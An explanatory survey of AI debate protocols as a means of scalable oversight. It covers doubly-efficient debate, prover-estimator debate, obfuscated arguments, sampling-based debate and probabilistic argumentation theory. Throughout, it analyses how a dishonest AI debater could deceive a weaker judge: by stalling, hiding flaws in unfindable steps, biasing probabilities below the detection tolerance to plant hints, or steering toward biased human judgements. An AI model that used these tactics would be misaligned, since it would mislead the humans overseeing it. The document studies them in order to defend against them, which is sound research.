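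Competition can also backfire if each side can investigate only its own claims. In an example from *Competition in Persuasion*, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of being highly effective for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. If neither company discloses how well its drug works, each sells to 25% of patients. A company that discloses alone sells to only 20%, while its rival sells to 40%. If both disclose, each sells to 34%. Both would sell more if they both disclosed, but each sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does. If the companies could publish results about each other's drugs, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. AI debaters should therefore be able to investigate the other side's claims as well as their own.

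Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that everyone investigates at the same time. When the parties take turns instead, they may all stay quiet because each expects that revealing one fact would lead the others to reveal something worse.

Their proofs also assume that the judge processes every message effortlessly, so nobody can bury useful information under useless messages. Without this assumption, as in feature debate, stalling becomes a good strategy. Limited attention is the more realistic assumption for AI debate, where the judge is supposed to be weaker than the debaters.

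### Letting debaters challenge claims

Rohin Shah objected that feature debate leaves out much of what makes debate powerful. Debaters can't make broad claims and challenge parts of each other's claims, as they can in the original proposal, so the judge learns only from the facts they show. Shah thought this reduced what debate could settle from PSPACE to P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time.

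Challenges solve the manufacturing example easily. Alice says that all ten steps went right and asks Bob to name one that didn't, and the judge can check whichever step he names. In the clerk example, the debaters can count the reversals in each half of the group and keep splitting the halves, as in the prime-counting example. Alice can also answer a stalling objection by challenging Bob on that point alone, without delaying the rest of her case.

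Shah was also less worried about questions that can't be split up in this way, because a judge who starts and ends at 50% hasn't been helped by the debate but hasn't been misled either. He pointed out that the judge keeps swinging between answers only in a world the judge had good reason to think very unlikely. Kovařík replied that a judge with mistaken starting beliefs could have the same trouble in an ordinary world. Kovařík agreed that challenges would fix the particular examples, but expected similar problems to appear elsewhere, because some true claims would still take too long to explain to a given judge.

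Uncertain evidence makes challenges harder to settle. Alice could sum up her twenty small studies in one sentence, claiming that each favors the drug by a factor of 1.2, and invite Bob to challenge any one of them. Suppose he picks the seventh and says the factor is really 1.1. The judge can check what the study found, but can't look up how strongly the finding supports the drug. If the factor is really 1.1 for all twenty, the evidence supports a 63% chance of success instead of 91%, because the small differences multiply.

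## Can a judge check probabilities claimed inside an argument?

The judge could try to settle the dispute over the seventh study by asking many people about it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out when this kind of check can keep debaters honest in a long argument. In their protocol, Alice attaches a probability to every uncertain step, and Bob may dispute one of those probabilities. The judge tests the disputed probability by asking the same question many times.

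Doubly-efficient debate is so called because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The 2018 theory limited only the judge's work, so an honest debater might have to search through every possible solution to win.

### A judge whose answers vary

In the simplest version, the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This takes very little reading. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider arguments written as logic circuits, which are networks of simple "and" and "or" operations, in *Debate is efficient with your time*. For a circuit with a million operations, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to learn which operation Bob chose and three to check it.

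People don't all give the same answer to a question, so the stochastic version of the protocol models human judgement as an oracle, a term from complexity theory for a box that answers questions without showing how. Asking the oracle a question is like asking a randomly chosen person to answer "yes" or "no", with a new person chosen each time. The oracle can also stand for other outside information, such as sensor readings.

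An argument is then a set of instructions that includes many such questions, and two groups of people who follow the same instructions might reach different conclusions, one "yes" and the other "no". Alice claims that the instructions would lead to "yes" at least two thirds of the time, and Bob disputes this.

### One round

In the paper's example, a researcher wants to combine the existing studies on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, which is a matter of judgement. For each study, the debaters do the following:

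1. Alice states the probability that a person would see a clear flaw, say 75%.
2. A separate copy of each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.53 give 0.15.
3. Since 0.15 is below 0.75, Alice treats the study as flawed and leaves it out. If the result had been above 0.75, she would have kept it.
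4. Bob either accepts the step or stops the debate and disputes the 75%.

If either number is random, the result is random too, so neither debater can control it. This addresses dishonestly chosen noise, which the 2018 proposal left as an open problem.

If Bob disputes the figure, the judge asks the oracle the question many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's 75%. If the two figures are close enough, Alice wins the whole debate; otherwise Bob does. If Bob never disputes a step, the judge accepts the argument's conclusion without asking the oracle anything.

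This test measures how often people say "yes", which may not match the probability the evidence supports, as with the ten judges voting on a drug. Developers could instead ask each person for a credence and have a computer draw "yes" with that probability. The share of "yes" answers would then match people's average credence.

People's average credence can still be wrong, and as Irving notes, more sampling corrects only for noise. If three quarters of people share a misconception about statistics, about three quarters of twenty million answers will still reflect it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how a protocol could distinguish real randomness from the judge's lack of knowledge.

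### How close is close enough?

Whether a judge can check these probabilities depends on how much the argument magnifies small errors in them. An argument is K-Lipschitz if changing each of the oracle's probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most Kδ.

Suppose an argument's result is the answer of one person picked at random from a hundred. If every person's chance of saying "yes" shifts by one percentage point, the chance of a "yes" result also shifts by one point, so K is 1. Now suppose the result is whether the number of "yes" answers is even. If each person's answer was certain but now has a 1% chance of switching, the result is wrong 43% of the time, and K is about 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it almost meaningless to ask for such a result, since an error about one person can reverse it.

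Alice's twenty small studies fall between these cases. A study that favors the drug by a factor of 1.2 raises the probability from 50% to 54.5%, and a factor of 1.1 raises it to 52.4%. That difference of about two points per study moved the conclusion by 28 points, so K is at least 13.

The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up if necessary. The judge then collects 192d² ln 100 answers and accepts Alice's figure if it differs from the observed share by less than 1/(4d).

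| K | d | Tolerance, in percentage points | Answers per dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 150 | 0.17 | 20 million |
| 13 | 1,950 | 0.013 | 3.4 billion |
| 100 | 15,000 | 0.0017 | 200 billion |

### Why the honest debater wins

When K is 1, the tolerance is 1/600. An honest Alice estimates each probability by simulating people's answers many times, and her figures are almost always within 1/1200 of the truth. The judge's estimate is also within 1/1200 of the truth at least 98% of the time. The two estimates therefore almost always agree to within 1/600, and Bob gains nothing by disputing an honest figure.

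An honest Bob makes his own estimates and disputes any figure that differs from his by at least 1/300. He almost always accepts figures that are off by less than 0.25 percentage points and disputes those that are off by 0.5 points or more. He may or may not dispute errors between those sizes, but if he does, the judge will almost certainly agree with him.

The errors that Bob lets pass have the same effect as putting the questions to a different population, whose chance of saying "yes" differs from the original's by less than 1/150 on every question. Since K is 1, the chance of a final "yes" also changes by less than 1/150.

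If the true chance of a final "yes" is above two thirds, an honest Alice therefore wins at least 60% of the time, after allowing for unlucky samples. If it is below one third, an honest Bob wins at least 60% of the time. Both results hold even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

A 60% success rate is enough because, as Irving (2023) explains in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, the rate only has to be above one half. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can make the result as reliable as we like, and about 130 repetitions are enough for 99%. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a computer-checked proof that the protocol is correct, though it counts only questions to the oracle, not other computation.

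### Twenty million answers

As long as K stays the same, the judge needs as many answers to resolve a dispute in an argument of a thousand steps as in one of a trillion. But at a minute each, twenty million answers would take about 166 years of full-time work. They would also have to be independent, so the judge couldn't keep asking the same few people.

The judge could instead have people carry out the whole argument, answering each question in it once. By definition, their conclusion would be right at least two thirds of the time. So when K is 1, a debate that ends in a dispute saves human effort only if the argument contains more than about twenty million questions for people.

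Better constants would help. The computer-checked version uses different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust if in doubt. The paper's proof also works with d = 20 when K is 1. If Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, is then used, the judge needs about 59,000 answers per dispute, and the honest side still wins at least 57% of the time.

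That is still too many people to ask about one step, but a model trained to imitate human raters could supply the answers. Its answers would have to match those of real people to within about one percentage point. Otherwise an honest Alice could lose a dispute because she had predicted real people correctly.

### Errors too small to punish

The protocol enforces only approximate calibration, because Alice can misstate any probability by less than the tolerance without penalty. With the published constants and K = 1, these errors hardly affect the verdict. An honest Bob would let errors of almost two percentage points pass when d = 20.

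A debater could still use small errors to hint at a separate claim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which Alice also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She could shift each probability slightly in a direction that hints at this. They prove that a bias below 1/(16d), or 0.04 percentage points when K is 1, has almost no effect on who wins. The hint gets stronger with every step, but with a bias that small it would take millions of steps to become clear.

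Their remedy is to let Bob dispute Alice's average error over a run of recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, while a constant bias remains. Detecting a bias of 0.04 points takes a run of 256 steps, and the judge has to check all of them.

### Questions in the middle

The guarantee covers only arguments that would end in "yes" more than two thirds or less than one third of the time. It does not cover a question where the argument would end in "yes" 55% of the time. Alice is wrong to claim that "yes" would come up at least two thirds of the time, but "no" is not a reliable answer either, so neither debater is right.

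The drug trial at 70% barely qualifies. If Alice's twenty studies each favor the drug by a factor of only 1.1, the overall probability of 63% doesn't qualify.

The checks on individual steps still work for these questions. When the true figure is 55%, the inequalities in the proof imply that an honest Alice gets a "yes" verdict at least 52% of the time, and that an honest Bob keeps that share to at most 60%. Developers could therefore repeat the debate about 400 times to measure the share of "yes" verdicts to within five percentage points. Taking the majority verdict instead would turn 55% into a plain "yes".

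The debaters could also argue about whether the probability is above 50%, by running the original argument 19 times and taking the majority result. If each run has a 55% chance of ending in "yes", the majority is "yes" 67% of the time, just enough to meet the guarantee. But the majority vote can magnify small errors by a factor of about 3.5, so a dispute takes about twelve times as many answers. Narrowing the excluded range around 50% further takes even more answers, and no finite number of runs removes it.

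### Writing out the whole argument

Alice has to write her argument as a series of steps that people could check if they had time to read them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation. A model might reach a correct conclusion through reasoning it can't write out this way.

Honest debaters must also estimate the probability of every uncertain step. For an argument with a thousand uncertain steps and K = 1, the published strategy uses about 50 million simulated answers per step, or 50 billion for each debater. Models supply these answers, so no human time is needed. But the proof assumes that the models can predict human judgement very accurately on any question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the models.

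In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They use a single model that must prove its result to the judge. Their main method works when a small fraction of wrong answers can't change the conclusion. A false conclusion then requires many false answers, so the judge can catch it by checking a sample. This condition also excludes arguments about whether a count is even, and the method assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Li and colleagues point out that the whole computation must be fixed at the start.

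Debaters can avoid writing everything out by splitting a claim into parts and arguing about only one of them, as in the prime-counting example. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) takes this recursive approach. The approach has to deal with obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaws are too hard for the opponent to find.

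## What happens when one debater must estimate and the other must attack the estimates?

In the prime-counting example, Bob had to know which half of the range contained Alice's false count. In an obfuscated argument, he may know that there is a flaw but have no way to find it.

### A flaw nobody can find

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find them quickly.

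A number that isn't prime always has a factor no larger than its square root. So Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Nine of these ten claims are true. She chooses the ranges so that the factor seems equally likely to be in any of them. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to pick one range to dispute, with one chance in ten of picking the right one. Alice then splits that range into ten more, and so on. After six rounds, Bob has one chance in a million of having picked the right range every time.

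Alice can produce this argument with little computation, but Bob could reliably refute it only by factoring the number. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives a less exotic example of the same problem, in which a programmer puts all the code for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also appeared without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

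The judge can't believe Bob just because he says there must be a flaw somewhere, since he could say the same about any long argument that is correct. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem only because Alice writes out her whole argument.

### The rules

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

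Suppose the claim is that most published studies of a drug found that it lowers blood pressure. A study counts if most of the hospitals that took part recorded a drop, and a person can check one hospital's records. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims, here one for each study.
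3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A computer draws a "yes" or "no" for every sub-claim from Bob's probabilities, and works out what those answers imply for the claim. If Bob has been consistent, the claim should come out true about as often as he said in step 1.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim to continue with. She says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high, splits it into parts, and the process repeats.
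6. In the last round, a person answers the remaining question directly.

Each round pays Alice

rᵏ × a × (result − p),

where p is Bob's probability for the current claim and the result is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The factor a is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The number k counts down to 0 in the last round, so the payments grow as the debate goes on. Bob receives the opposite of whatever Alice receives.

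Alice also gets an opening payment if her answer matches a "yes" or "no" drawn from Bob's first probability. The ratio r is 1/ρ, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its sub-claims. For ρ = 4 and two levels of sub-claims, the payments are:

| Stage | What the payment compares | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | Alice's answer with a draw from Bob's probability for the main claim | 1/64 |
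| First round | Bob's probability for the main claim with what his figures for the studies imply | 1/16 |
| Second round | Bob's probability for the chosen study with what his figures for its hospitals imply | 1/4 |
| Last round | Bob's probability for the chosen hospital with a person's answer | 1 |

### Why the payments grow

Suppose the claim about the drug is true and Alice says so. If Bob honestly says 100%, she earns 1/64 from the opening payment and nothing afterwards. If he lies and says 40%, her expected opening payment falls by 0.6/64, which saves him about 0.009.

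Alice says that 40% is too low. If Bob then tells the truth about the studies, his figures imply that the claim is certainly true, and he loses 0.6/16, or 0.0375, to her. To avoid this loss, he has to misreport his figures for the studies so that they also imply 40%.

He can spread this error over many studies. But with ρ = 4, an error of 60 points in the conclusion requires an error of at least 15 points in one of the studies, and Alice continues with that study. If Bob now tells the truth about its hospitals, he loses 0.15/4 to her, which is again 0.0375. If he misstates those figures too, he must be wrong by at least 3.75 points about one hospital. A person checks that hospital, and Bob loses 0.0375 in the last round.

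At each level, Bob can make his error up to four times smaller, so the reward for exposing it becomes four times larger. At whatever level he stops lying, he loses at least 0.0375 to save 0.009.

### Why a hidden flaw earns so little

In the factoring example, Alice is lying. Bob runs the fast test and assigns 0% probability to her claim that the number is prime. She then presents her ten ranges. Bob can't find the range that contains a factor, but he knows there is exactly one, so he gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor.

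Alice can pick a range and say that Bob's 90% estimate that it contains no factor is too low. Nine times out of ten the range contains no factor, and his estimate is off by 0.1. The tenth time it contains the factor, and his estimate is off by 0.9 in the other direction. Before the multiplier, she therefore wins 0.1 nine times and loses 0.9 once, which averages to zero. If she splits the range into ten smaller parts, Bob gives each part a 1% chance of containing the factor. With q sub-claims at each level, his typical error is about 1/q after one split and 1/q² after two.

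Bob's estimates also have to be consistent with each other. If he gave each range an independent 90% chance of being clear, all ten would be clear about 35% of the time. This would contradict his original estimate of 0%, and Alice could gain by calling that estimate too low. So he has to say that if the first nine ranges are clear, the tenth is certain to contain the factor.

Alice could beat these estimates if she knew more about where the factor was. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same methods of reasoning, as if they were copies of one model. If Alice is a much stronger model, she might be able to hide flaws from Bob.

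### Estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth

Some flawed arguments have several mistakes, or have one in a place that isn't random. To cover these cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use outcome indistinguishability, an idea Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021.

Suppose there are two sets of answers to the same sub-claims: the true answers, and answers a computer drew at random using Bob's probabilities. Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if no test Alice can run gives noticeably different results, on average, for the two sets. Alice expects to win nothing if she bets against Bob's probabilities on the randomly drawn answers. If his estimates are indistinguishable from the truth, she also expects to win almost nothing when she makes the same bets on the true answers.

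This is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose Bob's 90% estimates are right 90% of the time overall, but only 80% of the time for studies with fewer than fifty patients. He is calibrated, but Alice could notice the pattern and bet against him on small studies. Bob has to remove every such pattern that isn't too complicated for Alice to find.

To prove that suitable estimates exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. If Alice has a test that reveals an error in his probabilities, they adjust the probabilities to reduce it, then look for another such test. They show that this process must stop after a limited number of adjustments.

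Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, because every adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not how to build him. Developers would have to hope that training finds one.

### How sensitive can an argument be?

The protocol can reward an honest Alice only if Bob can't hide a large error in the conclusion behind tiny errors in the sub-claims. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in Bob's overall probabilities for the sub-claims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε.

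Suppose two thirds of the studies support the drug and the conclusion depends on a majority. To overturn it, Bob has to declare at least one sixth of all the studies wrong, which is a quarter of those that support the drug. His best approach is to pick a quarter of the supporting studies at random and declare them all wrong at once. Each supporting study then has a 25% chance of being declared wrong, and the conclusion always fails. If he did this only 20% of the time and told the truth otherwise, the probability for each supporting study would be off by 5 percentage points and the probability for the conclusion by 20.

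The ratio is 4 in both cases. Bob can't do better, because every draw that overturns the majority must flip at least a quarter of the supporting studies. So ρ = 4.

The correlation between the errors matters. If 66 of 99 studies support the drug and each of those 66 had an independent 5% chance of being declared wrong, about three would flip on average. Overturning the majority takes 17 flips, so independent errors would almost never do it.

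The original 2025 paper's definition of stability didn't deal properly with such linked errors. It assumed that Bob's probability for each sub-claim, given the answers drawn for the earlier ones, was nearly right whatever those answers were. It also required errors to shrink between the sub-claims and the conclusion. But errors need not shrink if Bob can make them occur together. With probability ε, he can flip every sub-claim needed to overturn the conclusion, so the conclusion is also wrong with probability ε.

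The corrected version of July 2026 uses Bob's overall probability for each sub-claim and allows errors to grow by a factor of up to ρ. The payment ratio is now 1/ρ, and the estimator in the proof needs more computing power.

### What the protocol guarantees

The first guarantee, completeness, is that an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any Bob, however powerful, where d is the number of levels of sub-claims. This holds if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable at every level. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, she earns at least 1/64 on average.

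The second guarantee, soundness, limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average payment below

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that can be as small as we like if Bob has enough computing power. An Alice who is right on 90% of questions can then earn at most about 0.9/64, so she would do better by being honest. Soundness holds even when her arguments are unstable and full of hidden flaws. An honest Alice needs stability to get credit for true claims, but a dishonest one can't escape by violating it.

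Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using this difference to monitor training. If Alice's average payment settles well below 1/64, the developers know she isn't reliably producing correct answers with stable arguments.

Bob's computing cost, measured partly in calls to a copy of Alice, grows like

q × 2³ᑫ × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question. The dangerous term is 2³ᑫ. It appears because Bob has to keep track of every possible combination of answers to the q sub-claims, and it makes each additional sub-claim at least eight times as expensive. For ten sub-claims, 2³ᑫ is about a billion. For 99 studies, it has 90 digits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the number of sub-claims stays fixed as questions get longer. A trained model might find shortcuts for simple arguments like a majority vote, but the proof doesn't promise any.

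The margin η must also be small compared with 1/64, or a dishonest Alice could make up the difference. If η is a tenth of 1/64, 1/η² is about 410,000.

### Sampling instead of estimating

For a majority vote among studies, Bob can check some studies at random instead of using probabilities for every combination of answers. Li and colleagues turned this idea into a much simpler protocol that works for the same class of stable arguments.

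Alice divides her claim into sub-claims as before, but now she has to commit to a "yes" or "no" for each. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick a sub-claim at random, where the debate continues. A person answers the last question, and Alice wins if her answer matches theirs.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, but the claim is false. At most 49 papers can really support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of finding an error. But if she says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error is enough to remove her majority, and Bob may have only a 2% chance of finding it.

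| What Alice says | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| All 99 papers support the claim, and all are needed | 1 of 99 | 99 |

For more complicated arguments, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, ρ. He then picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to their weights, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. In the first row of the table, he gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

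Computer scientists already knew this number as fractional block sensitivity. It equals the ρ in the corrected definition of stability.

If Bob follows this procedure at every level, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and two levels, this bound is 1/16, so running the debate 72 times would catch a false claim at least once with 99% probability. Bob only has to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion, not which of them are false.

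### Stronger guarantees, and a limit

Li and colleagues' protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways.

First, its guarantee applies to every question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only that lying can't benefit Alice on average across the kinds of questions used in training. This gives her an incentive to be honest, but a judge can't use it to decide who is right in a particular debate.

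Second, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it works best whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, honesty is best only in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Alice must commit first, because the right estimates for Bob depend on what she can detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating this in training by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to train.

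Even then, a winning strategy might exist that training never finds. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* studies debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from the verdicts. In some of its examples, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also do more damage than wrong labels in ordinary training. The paper constructs cases where perfect judging would allow at most m mistakes, but k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to m × k.

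Repeated debates are also vulnerable to errors by the judge. Suppose people answer the last question wrongly 1% of the time at random. Over 72 debates, an honest Alice would have about a 52% chance of losing at least once, so developers couldn't reject a claim after one loss. They would have to run more debates and see whether she loses closer to 1% of the time or to 6%, the minimum for a false claim when ρ = 4. For an argument with ρ = 50 at both levels, Alice might lose only 0.04% of the time with a false claim, and the judge's mistakes would hide the difference.

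Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. Suppose every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and we can learn what people think only by asking them. To reach the right verdict 99% of the time, Bob and the judge together must ask at least 0.98 × ρᵈ questions, where d is the number of levels. With two levels, that is 16 questions for ρ = 4 and 2,450 for ρ = 50.

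The same obstacle appears when a single AI system has no opponent. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which implies that the judge may have to check every answer if the conclusion depends on all of them being right.

The lower bound might not apply if the debaters could do more than ask people questions. Bob might be able to predict people's answers, for example, or exploit Alice's own limited computing power. Li and colleagues leave open whether either would help.

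### True claims that lose

Both protocols reject some true arguments. Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 papers support it, and exactly 50 do. Both debaters may know the claim is true, but with a limit of ρ = 4, Alice still loses under Li and colleagues' rules as soon as Bob points out how sensitive her argument is.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice loses money more gradually. Suppose the 600-digit number is prime, and she tries to prove it by splitting the possible factors into ten ranges and then splitting one of those into ten. This argument has ρ = 10, but the payments are set for ρ = 4. Bob falsely says that the number has a 0% chance of being prime. He then gives each range a 10% chance of containing a factor, and each part of the chosen range a 1% chance. A person checks one part and finds no factor, so Alice earns 0.01. She would have earned about 0.016 if Bob had told the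 truth, so he profits from lying.

Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural when an argument depends on fuzzy human judgements. It makes less sense for a mathematical proof, where every step has to be right and people can often check each one with near certainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

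Another way to make an argument more stable is to support each sub-claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. If three studies each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three rely on the same data and would all be wrong together, the chance is still 10%. The protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent, and a dishonest Alice could benefit if it isn't, so the guarantee against her requires assuming independence.

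Beth Barnes, who ran the earlier experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, was impressed by the theory but argued that it doesn't solve the examples that first revealed the problem. She had wanted a way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are also long and delicate, but the protocol doesn't handle delicate arguments at all. She would like a protocol that could identify when the debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one. For example, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a step in a proof is sound, so their failure to find a flaw is good evidence that there isn't one, whereas failing to factor a 600-digit number is not good evidence that it is prime.

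Irving agreed with her. He said his team hoped to run more experiments with people and to build question sets designed to produce obfuscated arguments. He thought most experiments since the original ones had been too weak to detect the problem.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that Alice can also exploit human bias because she chooses both the sub-claims and where to continue. If people tend to call cheerful claims true and gloomy ones false, she can lead Bob to a question where people's answers contradict each other. He then has to disagree with either the person or his own earlier estimates, and he is penalized either way. Irving replied that such a bias could make the conclusion wrong even if people checked every part of the argument, so a better way of choosing which part to check may not fix it.

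### Debating a probability

Both protocols assume that every question has a fixed "yes" or "no" answer, so Bob's 90% reflects ignorance rather than chance. This makes it hard to debate whether next year's drug trial will succeed, because no one can answer the last question until the trial is over.

The debaters could instead argue about whether the evidence supports a probability of at least some threshold. Recall Alice's twenty small studies (a factor of 1.2 each) and the one strong item against the drug (a factor of 4), which together support a probability of 91%. Suppose everyone accepts the strong item, and a study counts for nothing if it turns out not to support the drug as strongly as Alice says. The sensitivity of her argument then depends on how much she claims:

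| Alice's claim | Studies that must fail to overturn it | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The probability is at least 60% | 11 of 20 | 1.8 |
| The probability is at least 80% | 5 of 20 | 4 |
| The probability is at least 90% | 1 of 20 | 20 |

All three claims are true, but with a limit of ρ = 4, Alice can defend only the first two. She has to leave some room for error, so the judge gets a cautious lower bound. A second debate could set an upper bound in the same way.

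People still have to judge how strongly each study supports the drug, and the debaters have to agree in advance on how to combine the studies. In a majority vote, for example, a weak study would count as much as a strong one.

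## What does argumentation theory offer for weighing uncertain arguments?

Agreeing on how to combine twenty studies is one case of the general problem of drawing a conclusion from arguments for and against a claim. Argumentation theory, a field that draws on logic, law and AI, offers several methods for doing this. In some, a judge works out which arguments survive the objections. In others, a computer gives every argument a score between 0 and 1. These scores look like probabilities but usually aren't calibrated.

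### Which arguments survive

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out the model that most later work extends. He wanted to capture the old saying that "the one who has the last word laughs best". His model leaves out what the arguments are about and records only which ones attack which. The earlier dispute over the laboratory's license contains three arguments:

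- A: The early study went well, so the drug will succeed.
- B: The laboratory that ran the early study had lost its license.
- C: The laboratory regained its license before the study began.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C stands, B falls and A stands again.

Dung calls a set of arguments admissible if its members don't attack each other and together they attack every argument that attacks any of them. The set {A, C} is admissible, but {A} isn't, because A doesn't attack B. A preferred set is an admissible set that isn't part of a larger admissible set. The grounded set is a more cautious choice. We build it by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, then repeatedly adding every argument the set defends until there are none left to add. In this example, both methods give {A, C}.

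The grounded and preferred sets can differ when arguments attack each other. In a standard example, Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests he wasn't a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker, which suggests he was. This gives two preferred sets, one for each conclusion, and an empty grounded set.

The drug trial has the same structure if Alice argues that the early study shows the drug will succeed and Bob argues that the failures of similar drugs show it won't. Dung's model gives two preferred sets and an empty grounded set, whether the evidence supports a 51% or a 99% chance of success. An unanswered objection also completely defeats the argument it attacks, even if the objection is very doubtful.

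Thimm, in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, shows how unhelpful this can be in medicine. He imagines five drugs for one disease, some of which interfere with others, and treats each drug as an argument. A doctor who accepts every drug in at least one preferred set would give four of the five, while a doctor who accepts only the drugs in all the preferred sets would give none.

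A debate judge could still use Dung's model to map which arguments attack which. The map shows which objections nobody has answered and which disputes matter most. In the license example, A survives only if C holds, so the judge should check when the laboratory regained its license.

### Two ways to add probabilities

*Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) describes two ways researchers have added probabilities to Dung's model. In the constellations approach, people are unsure which arguments and attacks are part of the debate. In the epistemic approach, they know the arguments and attacks but are unsure how much to believe each argument.

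Li, Oren and Norman, in *Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks*, take the constellations approach. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to use argument A. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob knows about the lost license, and a 60% chance that she can find the record of its renewal. If these are independent, there are four possible debates:

| Arguments available | Probability | Does A survive? |
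| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | Yes |
| A and B | 0.2 | No |
| A and C | 0.3 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 0.3 | Yes |

A therefore survives with probability 0.8. This is useful for planning what to say, but it isn't the probability that the drug will succeed.

The result also depends on the independence assumption. If Alice always finds the record when Bob knows about the license, A survives every time. If she tends to miss it in exactly those cases, A may survive only 60% of the time. The number of possible debates doubles with each uncertain argument, so thirty uncertain arguments give about a billion debates. Li, Oren and Norman sample debates at random instead of listing them all. With their formula, about 10,000 samples are enough to estimate the probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

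Hunter and Thimm (2014), in *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information*, take the epistemic approach, giving each argument the probability that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. They have in mind a television viewer who can't reply to a debate but can decide what to believe. If three arguments attack each other in a circle, Dung's model accepts none of them, but a viewer who believes one and disbelieves the other two can resolve the conflict.

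Hunter and Thimm consider several rules for these beliefs. Under one, which they call coherence, if B attacks A, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Another requires the probabilities of an argument and all its attackers to add up to at least 100%. Someone who follows both rules and gives C a 90% probability must give B 10% and A 90%. But a valid license doesn't make a small study strong evidence, so 90% may be far too high for A.

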